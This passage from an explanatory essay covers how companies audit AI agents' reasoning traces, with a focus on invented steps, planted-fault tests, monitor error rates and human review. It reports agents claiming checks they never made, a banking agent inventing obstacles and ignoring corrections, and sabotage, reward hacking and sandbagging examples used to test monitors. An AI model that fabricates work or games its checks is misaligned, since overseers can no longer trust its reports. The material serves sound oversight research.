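In one example, a model was asked how many people an arena seats. It guessed 3,700 in a candidate trace, based on a range of 3,500 to 4,000, and the audit flagged this as an unjustified inference. To repair the trace, the model replaced the guess with the exact figure from a retrieved source. This counts as a real repair because the model went back to the evidence and the answer could change.

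Yuan and colleagues tested the method on HotpotQA's multi-document questions, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The last column gives the share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

| Method | Flagged steps | Traces with no flagged step | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step prompting | 27.4% | 24.9% | 38.3% |
| Debate between several agents | 23.9% | 36.7% | 43.1% |
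| SAVER without repair | 37.6% | 33.7% | 44.0% |
| Full SAVER | 9.1% | 81.4% | 43.7% |

The fall in flagged steps is large, but the same auditing protocol guides the repair and scores the result, so a loop that edits a trace until the audit flags nothing will score well. The audit also relies on the underlying model, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases can affect the audit's results. If the model can't detect a fault, the repair won't fix it and the score won't count it. The 81.4% is therefore the share of traces that passed this audit, and could be well above the share that would pass if rechecked against the source documents.

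The repair did not improve the answers either. Accuracy was 43.7% with repair and 44.0% without it, and on a second set of questions it was 47.7% and 48.1%. SAVER beat ordinary prompting by more than five points, but so did the version without repair, so the gain probably comes from writing several candidates and choosing among them.

### What a repaired trace explains

If an agent gives the same answer before and after a repair, the repaired steps can't have led to the original answer, because they didn't exist yet. The new trace may be grounded and decision-consistent, but it is a justification and is little evidence of how the agent works. The HotpotQA averages don't establish that every answer stayed the same, because some repairs may have corrected an answer while others made a correct one wrong. Counting the changes in each direction would show whether this happened.

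Yuan and colleagues prefer small edits with good reason, since an auditor can see exactly what changed. Writing a new trace from scratch makes it hard to tell which change answers the complaint, and so hard to be sure that the original fault is gone.

A preference for small edits also favors keeping the conclusion, even when it is wrong. Once the gap in the invoice trace is corrected to 10%, it contradicts the approval. The model could resolve the contradiction with either of two short edits: changing "approve" to "reject", or adding that the finance department has waived the limit for this supplier. Requiring a source for each step would catch the invented waiver. If software applies the payment rule, as in re-verification, the model doesn't make this choice at all.

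A justification written afterwards can still help the company defend the payment or the refusal, provided every step has a source and the rule follows from them. But the company should keep the original trace next to the repaired one, because only the original shows that the agent claimed a check it never made.

### When an invented step becomes a premise

If nobody catches the delivery claim, the agent updates the stock records to show the goods as received. A second agent reads those records and cancels a repeat order, and a third promises the goods to a customer. An auditor who checks the third agent's work will find a real stock record behind that promise. Correcting the first trace won't remove the error, because the invented delivery is now part of the source data. Someone also has to find and correct everything the claim affected.

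Errors spread between tasks through memory in the same way. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose stored examples had linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a number. On a new problem, the agent doubled the result and answered 122, even though it had noted that the correct answer was 61.

The lessons agents write about their own failures are a particular risk. In a design called Reflexion, an agent that fails a task writes a short diagnosis and reads it before the next attempt. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined old logs of GPT-3.5 Turbo doing simulated household tasks this way. In 16 of the 50 tasks that required at least one diagnosis, the agent kept writing near-copies of its earlier diagnoses. None of the 121 diagnoses in those 16 tasks named the object the task was about. One task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14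 diagnoses were about a tomato and a microwave. The agent had seen the correct task at the start of every attempt.

Dixit and colleagues then erased the memory before each attempt. The agent solved two of the 16 tasks on the first attempt, whereas with memory they had taken 7 and 8 attempts. It did not solve the other 14 in ten attempts, so false lessons were not its only problem. It is unclear how much the false lessons hurt the agent on those 14 tasks, because the paper lists 2 to 14 attempts to solve them with memory but elsewhere counts all 16 as unsolved.

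Replacing the agent's diagnosis with evidence helped a little. A program extracted the actions that had produced no effect or that the agent kept repeating, and put them in the prompt for the next diagnosis. The share of diagnoses that named the right object rose to 86%, and the agent solved 3 of the 16 tasks. Some of that rise must come from the prompt itself, which restated the task and asked for exact object names. A newer model, GPT-4o mini, named the right object every time without this help but solved only two tasks, so a correct diagnosis did not ensure that the agent could do the task.

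Deleting a false lesson may not be enough either. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that when an agent acts on a lesson, the software records those actions, and the agent may later draw the same false lesson from the record. They compared agents that stored their lessons with agents that wrote a new lesson for each task and discarded it afterwards, keeping only the records of what had happened. Discarding lessons worked better in all four settings they tested. Llama 4 Scout completed 54.7% of household tasks when it discarded lessons and 26.7% when it stored them. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. The records can still pass on an error, but the agent may read them differently for each new task.

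### Correcting early

Even within one conversation, true data may arrive too late. In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) gave a GPT-4o banking agent conflicting rules, such as having to help with a bill it could not access. The agent began to invent obstacles, including a slow transfer between two computer systems that its instructions never mentioned. The researchers supplied the customer's real balance and next payment at different points.

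| Pressure | Data supplied at turn | Turns with invented obstacles so far | Agent's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 5 | 0 | Used the data |
| Moderate | 10 | 1 | Acknowledged the data but still claimed system problems |
| Moderate | 15 | 3 | Ignored the data |
| Moderate | 20 | 6 | Ignored the data |
| High | 10 | 2 | Ignored the data |
| High | 15 | 5 | Ignored the data |

The correction worked fully only when the agent had not yet invented anything, so it prevented a fabrication but never completely reversed one. Each row is a single trial with one model, and Rodríguez and colleagues call for replication. The high-pressure rules also forbade the agent to retract earlier claims, which could explain those two rows even if the invented story had no influence of its own. The moderate-pressure rows are harder to dismiss, and they fit the finding that wrong reasoning in the context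 biases later reasoning towards it.

### When to check and what to store

The software should check any claim that other steps depend on before the agent builds on it, not at the final decision, and always before an irreversible action or a write to shared records. For the invoice agent, the software should check the order value as soon as the agent states it, and check delivery before the agent updates the stock records. If a step fails, everything derived from it loses its verified status until the software has recalculated it. After one or two failed repairs, the case should go to a person, because further attempts mostly increase the chance that a bad trace passes.

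Memory needs stricter rules than a single trace, since a stored claim can affect tasks that nobody has planned yet.

| Material | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| Tool results and records of actions | Store them unchanged, with the date |
| Verified claims | Store them with their source and date |
| Inferences | Store them with a list of the claims they depend on |
| Untested steps | Leave them out, or store them as "not checked" |
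| The agent's lessons about its own failures | Use them for the current task, then discard them |

The list of dependencies lets the software find the claims that depend on one that later turns out to be false. If three agents copied "delivery confirmed" from the same trace, the company still has one unsupported claim, so the repetition shouldn't count as confirmation. *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) includes this rule in a policy that gives less weight to copied or otherwise related traces, checks for contrary evidence, and then accepts a proposed memory, rejects it or sends it for review.

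A check at this point can accept unsupported memories or reject sound ones. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) examines whether a checker is more likely to reject a valid memory when asked to confirm more details about it, even when every detail is true. It also tracks whether later rewriting drops qualifications about timing and certainty. "Two of four pallets had arrived by Tuesday" can easily become "the goods arrived", so the software should keep the original wording and return to it whenever a decision depends on the claim.

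## Measuring misses, false alarms and cost

A company that re-verifies its agent's traces still needs to know how many invented steps the checks miss and how many sound steps they reject. It has to run the checks on steps it already knows to be invented or sound. A tester can plant faults in sound traces, or people can label real steps by comparing them with the source data.

### Planting faults

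The tester starts with traces that people have fully verified and makes one change to each, either in the trace or in a test copy of the execution record. The table gives an example for each of the six kinds of bad step, based on an invoice trace in which the order really is for 4,000 euros and the agent carried out every check.

| Kind of fault | Change to the sound trace or its record |
|---|---|
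| Action that never ran | Delete the warehouse query from the record, but keep "the warehouse confirmed delivery" |
| Misread result | Change the order value in the trace to 4,100 euros |
| Skipped check | Keep the claim to have read the whole contract, but delete the record of its last page |
| Guess stated as fact | Change "freight costs may explain the higher price" to "freight costs explain the higher price" |
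| Absence claimed after a narrow search | Shorten the ledger search in the record to one month |
| Success despite a noted failure | Add a failed lookup to the record and leave it out of the final report |

The tester should report results for each kind of fault, because an overall rate can hide a serious weakness. A checker that catches 360 of 400 planted faults (90%) might have caught 340 of 350 misread values but only 20 of 50 guesses stated as fact. The detection rates of Basu's receipts also varied with the kind of error. The test needs enough cases of each kind to estimate its rate well. If a checker catches 9 out of 10, its true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%, at 95% confidence. Catching 45 out of 50 narrows the range to between 79% and 96%.

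Planted faults also have to resemble real ones. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, needed convincing wrong answers for a study of how people check data that AI has extracted from articles. They had the model that wrote the right answers generate "plausible but incorrect answers", then edited these to match the right ones in format and level of detail. For example, the wrong answer for the location of a study in Scotland was Alberta, Canada.

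METR (2025) built a set of 10,919 agent logs for testing monitors. It created the sabotage examples by instructing a model to sabotage tasks, then having another model remove any mention of the instruction from the reasoning. It edited all the reasoning traces the same way so that signs of editing would not reveal the sabotage. METR warns that the sabotage examples are often too obvious.

A tester can look for such giveaways by running the checker once with the trace alone and once with both the trace and the execution record. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for monitors that look for cheating. If a checker can find misread order values without the record, it is probably detecting the wording of the planted faults. The same study counts false alarms separately for honest failures and honest successes. Tests of an invoice checker need this split too, because the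 checker might reject any trace that reports a problem, including one that contains an accurate "not checked".

The test set must also contain sound traces that the tester has left unchanged. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to find behaviours planted in other models. Under the first two reward schemes, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or report conclusions they had not established. To keep false positives low, the training also had to include models with nothing planted in them.

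### Labelling a random sample

Planted faults measure how well a checker finds the problems its tester thought of. To learn how often real faults occur and how often the checks miss them, people have to label a random sample of decisions, including some that passed the checks.

People don't always agree on the labels. In *AgentHallu*, by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), graduate-level annotators agreed 98.9% of the time on whether an agent's run had gone wrong, but only 77.9% of the time on which step was responsible, before they discussed their disagreements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) resolved disagreements by having three people label each case and taking the majority view. The cases were debt claims that a Los Angeles court had granted, and each annotator spent an average of 14.1 minutes per case.

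Wrong labels distort the measured error rates. METR estimates that 6% of the logs it presumed harmless but did not review have the wrong label, so it reports results only for reviewed logs. Suppose 6% of the steps labeled "sound" in a test are actually bad, and the checker catches 90% of bad steps and wrongly rejects 3% of good ones. Its measured false-alarm rate would be about 8%, but most of those apparent false alarms would be bad steps mislabeled as sound.

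### What the error rates mean for 1,000 decisions

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions of eight steps each, and 5% of the steps are ungrounded. That makes 400 bad steps and 7,600 good ones. If faults are independent, the share of decisions with at least one is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

A checker that catches 90% of bad steps and wrongly rejects 3% of good ones finds 360 of the 400 and raises 228 false alarms. The probability that a step is a missed fault is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, and the probability that it is a false alarm is 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0285. Over eight steps,

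decisions with a missed fault = 1 − 0.995⁸ ≈ 4%  
decisions with a false alarm = 1 − 0.9715⁸ ≈ 21%

The checker is right about 97% of steps, yet it flags at least one step in 457 of the 1,000 decisions, and 143 of those decisions have no fault. Of the 543 decisions that pass without a flag, 23 contain a fault. A random sample of 100 unflagged decisions would include only about four with a fault, too few to measure misses for each kind of step, so the company also needs planted faults.

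Real faults tend to cluster, as they did in Yang and colleagues' work reports. The middle column below places the same 400 bad steps in 100 decisions, four in each. The last column assumes that faults are independent again, that only three steps in each decision could change its outcome, and that the company checks only those three.

| | Independent faults | Clustered faults | Three decisive steps only |
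|---|---|---|---|
| Bad steps found | 360 of 400 | 360 of 400 | 135 of 150 |
| False alarms | 228 | 228 | 86 |
| Decisions with a bad step | 337 | 100 | 143 |
| Decisions with a missed bad step | 39 | 34 | 15 |
| Decisions with a false alarm | 207 | 206 | 83 |
| Decisions with any flag | 457 | 295 | 205 |

Clustering makes a bad decision much harder to overlook, because the checker would have to miss all four faults. But the table is calculated as if the checker's misses were independent. If a single misreading makes it miss all four faults in a decision, the 40 misses could let ten bad decisions pass. Clustering also raises the share of flagged decisions that are sound, from 143 of 457 to 195 of 295.

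Checking only the decisive steps cuts the number of flagged decisions by more than half. It also leaves 250 bad steps unexamined, which is acceptable only if no later task or other agent uses them.

### When faults are rare

If r is the share of cases with a fault, d the share of faults that the checker catches and f its false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

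With the rates above, 61% of flagged steps are bad. If a checker with the same error rates looked for severe overselling in whole coding sessions, 35% of its flags would be right at the 1.8% rate that Zhang found in public sessions, but only 3% at the 0.1% rate in Transluce's own sessions.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, reran METR's tests on logs of reward hacking and sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. These behaviors differ from confabulation, but detecting them also requires an auditor to read a long log and decide whether something is wrong. The tests used two of the original auditors and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. The sandbagging figure may be too optimistic, because those cases typically came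 from models told to sabotage their work.

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* summarises the results as 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. An auditor that catches nearly all misbehaviour and wrongly flags 5% of clean logs would produce that ratio if about 3% of logs contained misbehaviour.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors are not good enough for settings where nearly every case matters, but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An imperfect checker can do the second job because its known error rates can be subtracted out:

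true rate = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

In the example with independent faults, the checker flags 588 of 8,000 steps, or 7.35%. The formula gives (0.0735 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 5%, which is correct even though the checker missed 40 faults. But the estimate depends on accurate values for d and f. If the true rate were 0.1%, an error of half a percentage point in f would shift the estimate by much more than the rate itself.

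Auditing long logs can also be expensive. According to Hall and Thompson, METR spent roughly $400,000 on model use investigating the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents left about 1.2 million file fragments as well as their transcripts. METR warned that its analysis agents were often unreliable, and that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing.

### Finding the step that went wrong

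Flagging a whole trace is much less useful than flagging the faulty step. To test how well models find that step, Liu and colleagues collected 693 runs from seven agent systems, 443 of which ended in a plausible but wrong result. The faulty step was the earliest one whose correction would have led to the right result. The table shows the percentage of faulty steps each model identified, by kind of fault. "User" refers to incorrect messages from the user.

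| Model | Planning | Retrieval | Reasoning | User | Tool use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.4 | 45.1 | 64.4 | 50.7 | 14.6 | 41.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 42.7 | 54.2 | 43.8 | 15.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 29.9 | 28.1 | 53.4 | 61.6 | 3.9 | 35.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.9 | 30.5 | 44.9 | 43.8 | 19.4 | 33.4 |
| GPT-5 | 31.3 | 26.8 | 57.6 | 39.7 | 4.9 | 32.7 |
| Average of eight open models | 5.8 | 11.0 | 13.9 | 17.0 | 6.3 | 10.9 |
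| Random guess | 9.6 | 8.8 | 10.3 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 8.7 |

Faults in tool use were by far the hardest, and the five commercial models averaged 11.6% on them. These faults include missing calls and wrong inputs, such as a warehouse query the agent skipped or a ledger search that covered only one month. GPT-5 did worse on them than random guessing. A program that compares claims with the log can find many of these faults, so a company shouldn't leave that job to a model reading the whole trace.

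The scores are probably lower than they would be on an ordinary sample, because Liu and colleagues removed every run on which four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all agreed, which took out the easy cases. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

Long traces made the task harder. GPT-5 found the responsible step in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps, but in 23.9% of those with eleven or more. Showing the trace one step at a time raised the average across three models from 24.3% to 36.6%, while the input grew from 6,312 to 17,514 tokens. GPT-5 reached 42.7% this way, slightly above the best score in the table. The step-by-step method did not help the same models judge whether a run contained a fault, so the extra tokens are worthwhile mainly for runs already suspected of containing one.

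### What to show a human reviewer

When a checker raises a flag, a person often has to decide whether the flag is right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether reasoning traces and explanations help people who can't check an answer themselves. They gave high-school graduates eight difficult science and mathematics problems with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. They used five groups of 25 people and showed each group different material.

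| Material shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Explanation of why the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper concludes that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are right. The table supports this only for the explanations, and weakly. People who saw the trace accepted many more right answers and almost exactly as many wrong ones. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a seven-point difference could easily be chance. It is clearer that none of the material made people good at spotting errors, since even the best group accepted almost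 half the wrong answers.

People were poor judges of what helped them. They found the one-sided explanation most helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, even though a different model had written it afterwards. They found the actual trace least helpful.

People judge answers much better when they can see the source. Irons and colleagues had 162 people judge answers about news articles, and 70% of the answers were right. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had a model's explanation.

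| Material | Seconds per judgement | Answers accepted | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the group with explanations missed significantly more of the wrong answers. For answers that combined several facts, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations. The experimenters had told the model to justify each answer, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm.

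Quotations can make a model's recommendation easier to check. In Worledge and colleagues' trial, 66 law students reviewed debt cases with or without an AI assistant. The assistant picked out quotations, software discarded any not found in the case files, and the assistant wrote its recommendation from the rest. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. They caught most of its mistakes, but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation where students working alone got the answer right.

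Hiding the model's answer reduces over-reliance but also lowers people's accuracy when the model is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's two candidate answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right, with no significant gain when it was wrong. People who worked on smaller subtasks without seeing those answers showed less sign of over-reliance, but on the questions the model got right, they scored 25.1 points lower than people who saw its answers.

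When a delivery is disputed, the reviewer should first see the delivery note, the payment rule and a question such as "Have all the goods arrived?". The agent's claim can appear after the reviewer has answered. The full record should be one click away, because the selected passage may leave out a later note about returned goods. If no record can settle the question, it is better to show the reviewer arguments for and against than a one-sided explanation.

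Reviewers also tend to overlook rare faults. In a blog post, Voss describes a 2005 *Nature* study by Jeremy Wolfe in which observers missed about 7% of common targets but at least 30% of rare ones. A company can measure its own reviewers' miss rate by planting faults in their queue, as long as nobody acts on those cases.

### Matching the checks to the stakes

Human time is likely to be the largest cost. At the speeds Irons and colleagues measured, comparing all 8,000 steps in the example with full sources would take about 102 hours, while comparing only the 588 flagged steps with selected passages would take about five and a half hours. Business records may take longer to read than short news articles, but the ratio between the two times would probably still be large.

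Let L be the average loss that catching a fault prevents, c the cost of running the check and a the cost of dealing with a false alarm. Checking a step is then worthwhile if

r × d × L > c + (1 − r) × f × a

Suppose a check costs 10 cents and a false alarm costs 5 euros of staff time. With the example's error rates, the check pays for itself if each fault it catches saves more than about 5.40 euros. If only one step in 1,000 is bad, each caught fault has to save about 278 euros. A company should therefore estimate r separately for each kind of step.

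An evaluation should also weigh misses by their consequences. Worledge and colleagues distinguished between defects that should have stopped a court judgment, defects that should have reduced its amount, and defects the plaintiff could have corrected. With invoices, missing an invented delivery could cost the whole payment, while missing a wrong date may cost nothing.

| Decision | Suitable checks |
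|---|---|
| Cheap to reverse, such as sorting an invoice into a category | Code compares values with the records, and people label a small random sample |
| Routine payment | Software repeats the lookups that determine payment before the money leaves, and a person reviews the flags |
| Large or irreversible payment | Software and a second model re-verify every step and search for contrary records, and a person makes the decision |

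The measured rates apply only to the combination of agent, checker and task that was tested. Zhan and colleagues' claim checker, for example, was less accurate on scientific claims than on general ones. The company should repeat the planted-fault test whenever it changes the agent's model, the checker or the payment rules.
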